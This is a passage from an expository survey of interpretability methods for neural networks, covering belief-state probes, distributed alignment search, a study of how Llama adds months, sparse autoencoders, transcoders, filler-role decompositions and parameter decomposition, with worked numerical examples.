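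The simplest such process is a hidden Markov model. At each step it emits a token and may move to another hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two states, here called A and B. From A, the process always emits a 1, and it moves to B with probability p. From B, it emits a 0 and returns to A with probability q, and otherwise emits a 1 and stays at B.

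Suppose that p and q are both one half. An observer who sees a 0 knows that the process has just returned to A. After a 1, the observer can't be sure. The general rule for updating beliefs is

η_new = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

Here η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and T(x) is a table giving the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. The final 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. If b is the probability of being at B, seeing a 1 changes it to 1/(2 − b).

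| Tokens since the last 0 | Probability of being at B | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

A network that predicts this process perfectly has to keep track of b or something equivalent. If it encodes b linearly, some direction in its activations should place these four situations at 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Whatever came before the last 0 should not affect the position along that direction. Researchers test this with a linear regression from activations to beliefs.

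With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs can form an intricate fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported finding one such fractal, almost intact, in a linear projection of a small transformer's activations. (The residual stream is the running activation that every layer reads from and adds to.)

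Shai and colleagues then studied several processes running side by side. Two copies of the A-and-B process have four joint states, and a belief about them takes three numbers, since the four probabilities sum to 1. But if the copies are independent, two numbers are enough, one for each copy's probability of being at B.

The gap in dimensions between a joint belief and separate beliefs grows quickly with the number of processes. The experiment used five processes. Three were hidden Markov models with three states, and two came from a more general family, also with three-dimensional hidden states. At each step, the researchers merged the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so the data did not show which part of a token came from which process. A joint belief over all five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10.

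After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Linear regression recovered the predicted pattern of beliefs for all five processes. To find out where each process was represented, the researchers varied its output while holding the other four fixed. The five resulting subspaces had a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they barely overlapped. Larger networks gave similar results, even with ample room for all 242 dimensions.

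This is better evidence than a good probe score, because the prediction could have failed in more ways. The network could have used too many dimensions, mixed the processes together, or arranged its activations in some other pattern. The theory also specified in advance that the units would be planes, one for each process, rather than neurons or single directions.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. If an observer can't tell which tokens are random, its beliefs about the five processes become dependent on one another, so tracking each process separately loses information. At every noise level, the networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the activations later spread into more dimensions. At least early in training, the representational units matched the individual processes even when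 that made predictions worse.

In these experiments, however, each belief about a process corresponds to exactly one prediction for its next output, just as the second column of the table above determines the third. A network that tracked only next-token predictions would therefore pass the same test. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) distinguishes tracking beliefs from tracking only these predictions. Small transformers learned to predict the moves of a walker on a grid. In one version, the walker had to avoid obstacles and be back at its starting square after 20 moves. The researchers placed the obstacles so that three squares allowed the same next moves with the same probabilities but led to different futures.

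Just after the first attention step, the activations linearly encoded the walker's position and the time elapsed, which are enough to predict the whole remaining walk. Nearer the output, they matched the probabilities for the next move instead. The researchers also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the variables, because a variable can be easy to decode while accounting for little of the variation in the activations. Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted the walks equally well without a separate stage for position. So even if we know the process completely, we can't infer exactly where a network will represent it.

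### A hidden variable in ordinary text

This kind of test is limited to artificial data because nobody can write down the process that generates English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) partly overcomes this limit by adding a known process to ordinary writing.

Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, write text while a program pushed its activations along one of eight directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder and had no obvious relation to one another, but the program arranged them in a ring. At each token it kept the same direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbours. This produced roughly normal text with a hidden variable whose behaviour was known exactly. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model, the student, on 400,000 of these documents.

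Jerpelea compared the student's activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer, which was given the ring's probabilities and how Gemma would continue any text under each push. Even this observer identified the current direction only 76.2% of the time. Jerpelea fitted a linear regression from the activations to the observer's beliefs and tested it on new documents. At the best layer, the regression explained about half the variance in those beliefs (R² = 0.49), and the direction it ranked most likely was correct 57.7% of the time.

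Two control models weaken this evidence that the student had learned the process. The first learned from text that Gemma wrote without any pushes. Its R² was low, but it still guessed the direction better than chance because the eight directions correspond to features of normal text. The second learned from text with the same eight pushes, but the program jumped at random among all eight directions instead of moving around the ring. Without any training on the ring, this model still reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents and guessed 52% of the directions correctly.

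So most of the student's score comes from recognising the current push, and only the last 0.08 of R² can reflect knowledge of the ring. Jerpelea checked this using only the tokens before the direction first changed, where knowing the ring can't help, and found that the student and the second control did equally well. If they had also tied on the remaining tokens, the regression would have given no evidence that the student had learned the ring.

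Jerpelea also asked whether the student arranged the eight directions themselves in a ring. Averaging its activations for each direction seemed to produce a ring in the right order, but this could have been an artefact of the averaging. Just after a change, the activations still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so the averages for neighbouring directions become more similar. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first change, the ring no longer appeared in the two main dimensions of variation.

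A fainter ring remained elsewhere, where the best-fitting circle explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 ways of arranging eight items in a ring, whereas in both control models it ranked somewhere in the middle. This is fairly convincing evidence that the ring exists, but Jerpelea didn't intervene on it, so we don't know whether the student uses it.

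### Swapping a variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention directly tests whether a network uses a representation. We knew which neurons to swap in the handmade network for hierarchical equality, but in a trained network someone first has to find the right part of the activation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS finds the right part by learning a rotation of the activations.

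Their smallest example is a network that answers yes only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The hypothesis is that it stores each input separately and then combines them.

To test whether h₁ stores the first input, we can run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value from (1, 1). If h₁ does store the first input, that input should now count as 1, so the algorithm predicts an output of yes. But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, for a total of 1.54, and the network outputs no.

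Rejecting the algorithm at this point would be a mistake, because the hidden neurons hold the two inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, which we can undo. The combination y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁. If we swap y₁ instead of h₁ and rotate back, the hidden activations become 0.60 and 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts.

In a real network, nobody knows the angle beforehand, and there are thousands of dimensions instead of two. DAS works as follows:

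1. Write down the algorithm and pick one of its variables, V.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of coordinates, k.
3. Run the network on an original input o and a counterfactual input c, and record the activations h_o and h_c.
4. Rotate both activations, replace k coordinates of the original with those of the counterfactual, and rotate back.
5. Let the network finish its run, and compare its output with the algorithm's output when V takes its value from c.
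6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the outputs agree more often over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. Score the finished rotation on pairs that were not used to learn it.

The fourth step comes down to one formula:

h_new = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

R is a matrix with k columns, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Multiplying an activation by Rᵀ gives its k coordinates in the subspace. Multiplying a change in those coordinates by R converts it into a change in the activation, leaving everything outside the k dimensions as it was. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own subspace. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), a leftover subspace holds activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The researcher normally has to try several values of k, but the variant Boundless DAS,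 from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many coordinates to use.

The score is interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = (pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

If the answer is yes or no and both are equally common, guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5. A score near that level, at every layer and with every reasonable k, counts against the hypothesis, as long as the search for a rotation was good enough. The method also assumes that the variable sits in a linear subspace, so a network that stores it in some other way could fail the test even if it runs the hypothesized algorithm.

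Geiger and colleagues trained networks that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly, then looked for the two comparisons, one for each pair of objects. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found both with an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons got no higher than 0.60. They also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does the rest in the final step. This algorithm solves the task just as well, but its IIA was 0.52, so the network didn't seem to contain its variable.

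These scores were the best of three attempts and were measured on the same pairs used to learn the rotation, a more lenient standard than most researchers would accept now. DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance in small untrained networks, but it could in untrained networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input, which was a warning sign. A later section covers successes of this kind.

A perfect score can also leave it unclear what a unit represents. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car", because every taxi is a car. DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But when they searched inside that subspace, they found a part that carried the identity of the first word, with an IIA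 of up to 0.98. The network had apparently stored the two words side by side rather than the relation between them. The same check on hierarchical equality gave 0.51, which suggests that the equality network did store the comparison.

Scores in the middle are the hardest to interpret, but a failed prediction can be useful if we know which inputs it failed on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true or false. They tested whether a particular early activation already held the final answer, and got an IIA of about 0.78. They then looked for a large group of inputs on which swaps between almost any two members gave the predicted result. In nearly all of these inputs, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was o₃, and an activation that tracked only o₃ could pass for the final answer. The researchers added "o₁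 and o₂" to the algorithm as a variable, repeated the process, and recovered the rest of the structure.

### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) combined most of these methods to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, and that small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic compute with circles. An obvious hypothesis is therefore that Llama starts at August and rotates six steps to February. The alternative is that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

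Llama's mistakes already favour the second hypothesis. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was right every time when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% of the time when the answer fell past December. If it represented the months on a circle, going from December to January should be no harder than any other step.

The researchers then used DAS to locate three variables: the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. They did the same for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary addition. For each task they sampled 4,096 pairs of prompts that Llama answered correctly, and kept 512 of them for testing. In a typical swap, the original prompt asks for two months after April and the counterfactual asks for six months after October. Copying the starting month from the counterfactual into the original should make Llama answer December, which is two months after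 October.

The important step was at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads followed by a block of neurons called an MLP. Just before the MLP in layer 18, DAS could swap the starting month and the offset separately. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month had dropped by about 80 points, and DAS could swap the resulting month instead.

| Task | Starting item, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
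|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The scores on new pairs are high, except those for the two numbers in ordinary addition, which Llama may already have partly combined by then. Both algorithms have a starting month, an offset and a result, so either would produce a table like this one, and we can't use the scores to decide which hypothesis is right. The scores do show where Llama combines the inputs, which made a more decisive experiment possible.

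Just after layer 18, Llama should hold February if it has rotated around the circle, or 14 if it has added. To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied the result from a question about months into an addition problem. If the result were a month, Llama would have no reason to produce the sum, but it did so in over 60% of cases. This count includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, perhaps because Llama doesn't represent hundreds when it processes months. It never answered with a month.

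The swap also gave different numbers for questions that had the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, which both give March. When Llama got the month wrong, the swap still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, as it did with 30 for "twenty months after October". In those cases, Llama had done the addition but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The reverse swap also worked. When the researchers copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Across these swaps, it was about as accurate as on ordinary questions about months. It was less accurate on some of the other tasks, but still gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

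Probes could find the circle of months at the month's own token in every layer. At the last token, where the addition happens, the probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after Llama had combined the inputs. A researcher who had used only probes could easily have concluded that Llama adds months by moving around the circle.

The other circles at layer 18 represented ordinary numbers. A circle with period 10 places a number by its last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 share a point. A circle with period 2 separates odd from even. Together, circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 can identify any number in the range. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on addition alone, then used the probe directions to change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked on average, but they had to multiply the change by ten, and it largely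 failed on some prompts.

They also used the subspaces from DAS to find individual neurons. In the layer-18 MLP, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, whose output fell largely within the subspace for the result of an addition. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, and on months, with offsets of up to a year, from 81% to 37%. Setting all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on months. The search for the variables in the original hypothesis thus also revealed neurons and periods that the hypothesis did not specify.

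The weekday results fit the hypothesis less well. The researchers expected Monday to count as 1, but the swaps between weekdays and addition made sense only if it counted as 5, and the experiments with number circles worked best with Saturday as 0. They chose both numberings after seeing the results, so the weekday swaps are weaker evidence than the month swaps. They call this part "messy" and say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days, although zeroing the same 28 neurons cut its accuracy on weekdays from 92% to 41%. They also don't explain how Llama turns 14 into February, the step where it makes most of its mistakes.

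## The case for starting from activations, and how sparse dictionaries work

The methods described so far work only if someone knows what to look for. Researchers could test how Llama adds months because they already had two hypotheses about it. But a large language model also writes code, translates and refuses some requests. Structure-first researchers doubt that testing one behaviour at a time will ever cover everything it does.

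Even for a familiar behaviour, people tend to hypothesise that a network works the way a person would, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks often solve problems differently. Image models rely more on texture than people do, such as an elephant's hide rather than its shape, and some identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Small networks use circles for clock-style arithmetic, which made sense to researchers only in retrospect, and a search for carried digits would have missed them.

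In each of these examples, researchers knew what the network had learned to do but were surprised by how it did it. That is a reason to be wary of starting from a hypothesised algorithm, but not of starting from a training objective or a chosen behaviour, so the examples don't quite show that the task should come last. The main argument for starting with no behaviour in mind is that a large model does so many things.

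Starting from activations also rests on the hope that any property of the input a network uses repeatedly will leave a regular trace in its activity, whatever question a researcher is asking. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) add that we can understand a large layer only if it splits into parts that make sense separately, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the layer's size and nobody can examine them all.

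### Clusters as vehicles

The philosopher Nicholas Shea took a similar approach to the much smaller networks of the 1980s and 1990s. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he asked what the vehicles are in a network's hidden layers, the layers between its input and output. Most people had assumed that each neuron stands for something and that a pattern of activity stands for the combination. Shea thought this gave neurons absurdly complicated contents. One could even assign such contents to the neurons of an untrained network with random weights, by listing the inputs that happened to activate them.

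Shea proposed that the vehicles of representation are clusters. If we run a trained network on its training samples and plot the hidden layer's activations for each sample as a point, the points often gather in groups. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that turned written English into speech sounds, the hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, even though no output neuron marked that distinction. Shea takes clusters seriously because the next layer applies the same weights to every point, so nearby points have similar effects whatever those weights are.

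Researchers can also use clusters to compare networks whose neurons don't correspond. Shea drew on an experiment from 2000 in which Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the colours in four encodings, using between 1 and 96 input neurons, and had between 1 and 10 hidden neurons. For each network, Laakso and Cottrell measured the distance between every two samples in the hidden layer and ranked the roughly 196,000 pairs from closest to furthest. They then compared the rankings across networks.

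The rankings were similar in all the trained networks with at least three hidden neurons. They were not similar in the input layers, so the arrangement in the hidden layers did not simply come from the encodings. But the test compares whole arrangements, so two networks could match without having any clusters. Shea accepts this, and adds that two networks could also have clusters with the same contents in different places.

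Later work suggests that the result depends on what the networks categorise. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to a wider range of networks. Networks that categorised colours again agreed with one another, and their arrangements matched human judgements of colour. Networks that categorised faces could disagree, and their arrangements did not always reflect what people would call facial similarity. Townsend thinks the colour results support a rival view, that a layer represents a domain because the whole arrangement of points resembles that domain.

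Shea says that he starts with vehicles rather than contents, but he uses the task early on. He plots only the samples that the trained network classifies correctly, and the modeller decides what counts as correct. When the boundary between clusters is unclear, he suggests considering their possible contents, so that each cluster ends up with a fairly simple one. He concludes that theories of vehicles and of content have to develop together. Once someone has found a cluster, however, its position in activation space is enough to describe it, so on this account the task is not part of the vehicle.

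Shea also thinks a cluster represents something only if it helps to explain how the network performs on new samples. If a new sample falls in an existing cluster because it shares a task-relevant property with the training samples there, we can explain the network's correct answer by saying that the cluster represents that property. Shea contrasts this with an unpublished case in which a network seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs but failed on a new batch. The original tank pictures had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to distinguish the light.

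Current structure-first methods dropped the condition about correct answers. They also mostly dropped clusters, because a language model's activation has to carry many properties at once, such as whether a word is singular or plural, what language it is in and the topic of the text. For layers that superimpose several patterns, Shea suggested principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. But such methods can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions, as Sharkey and colleagues note, and that is too few if superposition is common.

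### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks whose neurons each have a single meaning, but gave up because training can favour neurons with several meanings even without superposition. They illustrate this with one neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose every text has one of four equally common properties, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one property, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to split its probability evenly among the other three, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two properties, the network always has to split its probability evenly between two words, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

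"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to decompose the activations of a trained network without changing the network itself. The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAEs were trained on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Most of the paper's analysis covers a dictionary with 4,096 entries.

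Each entry, or latent, has a direction dᵢ in activation space and a value fᵢ, which says how active it is on a given input. The encoder computes the values from the activation x:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

This is a weighted sum of the neurons plus a constant, with ReLU applied. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the constants b and cᵢ, and the directions dᵢ to minimise

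loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. Every direction has length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The smallest interesting case is the one from the first section, with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

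d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a network represents three properties along these directions, and an SAE has already found the directions. The SAE's encoder uses them as weights, and all its constants are zero.

| Active properties | Activation | Encoder sums before ReLU | Latent values | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
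| First at 2, second at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) |
| First and second at 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| All three at 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The SAE is exactly right when one property is active. When two are active, it either misses the weaker one or recovers both at half strength. The last row is the most worrying, because the reconstruction is perfect even though all three latents are wrong.

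The example also shows why the penalty is necessary. The three directions add up to zero, so the activation (2, 0) is 2d₁, but it is also 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, or 12d₁ + 10d₂ + 10d₃. All three have zero reconstruction error, but their latent values add up to 2, 5 and 32, so the penalty is smallest for the first.

The sparsity penalty also helps the SAE find the directions. A dictionary of left, right, up and down can rebuild any point in the plane, but it needs 0.5 of left and 0.87 of up to rebuild d₂. That is a total of 1.37, compared with 1 for the correct dictionary. If the three properties are equally common and occur one at a time, the average total is 1.24 for this dictionary and 1 for the correct one. The correct dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though the SAE is trained without labels for the properties.

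The penalty also makes the latent values too small. If the true strength is 2, the loss is lowest when the latent value is 2 − λ/2. Many researchers therefore use a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed.

Some latents stop responding to any input during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which used the top-k rule on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, counts a latent as dead if it stays at zero for 10 million tokens. It added a second loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, which eliminated nearly all dead latents.

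The researcher also has to choose the dictionary's size. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, but the gains come slowly. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), top-k SAEs with k = 16 reconstructed embeddings of astronomy abstracts, and the error fell in proportion to n^−0.12, where n is the number of latents. On that trend, doubling the dictionary cuts the error by about 8%, and halving the error takes about 320 times as many latents.

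An SAE's reconstruction error can matter a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues describe an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A linear map can predict much of the error from the activation, so the error is not just noise.

Bricken and colleagues tried several algorithms more powerful than the SAE for this kind of problem. They chose the SAE partly because it scales to huge datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information the network can't access. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the network's own MLP layers, so the network can plausibly access any information the encoder can extract. The same worry led Hewitt and Liang to prefer simple probes.

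### Naming and checking the latents

A trained SAE is a long list of unlabeled directions. To name a latent, researchers usually collect passages on which it is active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. A second model then uses this description to predict where the latent will be active in new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

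The passages that activate a latent don't reveal which similar passages fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures in an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, had the model write 10 similar ones, and checked whether the latent activated on those. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

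The failures don't seem to come from flaws in the new passages. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. Most of the clearly labelled latents did well, but a label such as "harmful requests" can still be misleading if the latent misses many harmful requests. The problem also got worse as dictionaries got larger. The test covered only about a fifth of the latents that Tian and colleagues sampled, because the others were too rare or did not respond reliably even to shortened versions of their own examples.

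Bricken and colleagues can also check a label by raising the latent's value and seeing whether the output changes in a way that matches the label. This check is separate from the SAE's training, because the loss doesn't depend on how later layers use an activation.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a layer, but not how the network gets from one state to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames just before an MLP. Intervening on this latent in one sentence might show that it helps activate another latent just after the MLP. But in a different sentence, the surname latent might have no such effect, or something else might activate the later latent.

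A transcoder deals with this by imitating the MLP. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output. In the version used in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of biological cells, the loss is

loss = |MLP(x) − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each latent now reads from the MLP's input and writes to its output. We can measure how strongly one latent affects another in a later layer by taking the dot product of the direction the first writes and the weights the second reads with. If the result is 0.4, each unit of the first latent's activation adds 0.4 to the second one's sum, on every input.

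This works only for routes that pass through MLPs and no attention layers. Attention moves information differently for each prompt, so *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends transcoders to an image generator, holds attention fixed for one prompt at a time, and its circuit diagrams apply only to that prompt. The fixed connections are also part of the transcoder, which may compute its outputs differently from the MLP even when those outputs closely match.

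### Is the method free of hypotheses?

Anyone who uses an SAE assumes a good deal about the form the units take, even though its loss has no terms for specific concepts such as verbs, months or refusals.

One assumption is that each unit is a direction and that the units combine by addition. When a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, an SAE has to describe the circle with several separate latents, and the dictionary does not record that they belong together.

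Another assumption is that the sparsest description is the right one. In the example with three directions, suppose that the first two properties nearly always occur together at equal strength. Their sum, d₁ + d₂, also has length one. A single latent for the pair adds 1 to the penalty, while two separate latents add 2, so the SAE may well learn the pair even if the network treats the properties separately. Similarly, when one property includes another, a latent for the broader one may not activate where the narrower one applies. For example, a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a latent for algebra already covers it. At the extreme, the sparsest dictionary would explain nothing because it would have one latent for every activation in the data.

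The researcher also chooses which part of the network to analyze. Most SAEs analyze activations from one layer, although a network may spread a representation over several layers or attention heads. Crosscoders, a related method, can analyze many layers at once.

The choice of training text may be the most awkward assumption for the structure-first side. Sharkey and colleagues describe a finding that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. Someone who chooses chat transcripts for this reason has already guessed which behaviour matters. So even if the method doesn't need a hypothesised algorithm, it is hard to keep the researcher's choice of behaviours out of it entirely.

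Still, these assumptions differ from a task hypothesis because they concern the format of the units and not their content, so a dictionary can contain units that nobody had thought of. The drawback is that they are much less specific than a hypothesised algorithm, and two training runs on the same data can return different dictionaries.

### Fillers and roles

The assumption that an activation is just a sum of directions for the concepts present is open to dispute. Under this assumption, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" should produce the same activation, because the order in which directions are added makes no difference. A network could avoid this by using unrelated directions for cats as the subject and cats as the object, but it would then need a separate direction for every combination of word and position.

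McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks instead combine two kinds of vector. A filler is an element, such as "cats", and a role is its position, such as "subject". In the simplest case, each letter is a number (A = 1, B = 2, C = 3), the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). Multiplying each letter by its role and adding the results gives (3, 1) for CA and (1, 3) for AC. In general, fillers are vectors too, and the full formula is

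activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is a filler, r is its role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the pattern needn't be visible in individual neurons. For one set of word lists, McCoy and colleagues used 300 nouns and 12 roles, which takes 312 vectors, while a separate direction for every noun-role pair would take 3,600.

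Their method, DISCOVER, fits this formula to a network's activations by minimising the squared error. It then replaces the activations with the fitted vectors to see whether the network still gives the right answers. The researcher has to specify the fillers and roles beforehand. In ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, roles based on a letter's position from both ends of the list worked at least 99.98% of the time. Giving every letter the same role worked badly. A scheme with 729 roles, based on neighbouring letters, also did worse than the both-ends scheme, which had only 21, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the difference.

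The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activations for the variable part of each prompt, at every layer, with vectors from the formula. They compared five sets of roles. The best set on all six tasks used task-specific roles, such as "adjective describing the object", and was based on the assumption that each token's activation holds that token and all earlier ones. With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36% of normal on every task.

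They also edited single parts of the real activations. In −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. These edits worked 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite", and the model behaved as if the economists were polite. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. The success of these edits is evidence that the model uses the structure, whereas replacing whole activations could have worked for other reasons.

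This doesn't rule out that the model stores each pairing separately, because the formula is flexible enough to imitate that. McCoy and colleagues therefore left out certain pairings when fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If pairings were unrelated, the best strategy would be to assign the n left-out fillers to the n empty positions at random, which succeeds once in n! attempts, or one time in six for three fillers. With larger numbers of left-out pairings, the formula did much better than this on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The case for systematic pairing is therefore weaker for arithmetic, even though the edits worked.

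The formula also seems to be more regular than the network's activations. In a separate test, a decoder learned to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activation at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of them exactly from the real activations and 96% from the formula's approximations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the structure only approximately. A good fit also doesn't show that they have identified the right roles, because a richer set of roles can reproduce a simpler one.

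If McCoy and colleagues are right about the format, an SAE could find one latent for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object" but miss the filler they share. But DISCOVER requires more guidance than an SAE, and the roles that worked best on GPT-OSS came from an analysis of each task. An earlier version, from 2020, could learn its own roles. McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it because they wanted to study how networks combine pieces of information in cases where the researchers already had a good idea of what the pieces were.

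## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Sparse autoencoders and DISCOVER both describe activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Some researchers think we should look for the units in the weights instead, because the weights perform those computations. On this view, a unit is a component of the weights that responds to one pattern and produces another.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that activation-based tools such as transcoders approximate a layer with a function of a different form. A transcoder usually has many more hidden units than the MLP it approximates, and often units of a different kind, so it can compute things that the MLP can't. If it produces the MLP's outputs by a different computation, it is a poor guide to how the network will behave on unusual text or which weights to change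 to fix a fault.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts. Any selection of the parts is a set of weights the original network could have had, so researchers don't have to guess what kind of function to fit. They still assume that the network uses different parts of its weights on different inputs, because otherwise there would be nothing to separate.

### Splitting a weight matrix

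A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, which turns an input x into (v · x)u. In other words, it reads the input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Parameter decomposition expresses each weight matrix W as a sum of these:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Δ is whatever the parts leave over, and training keeps it small.

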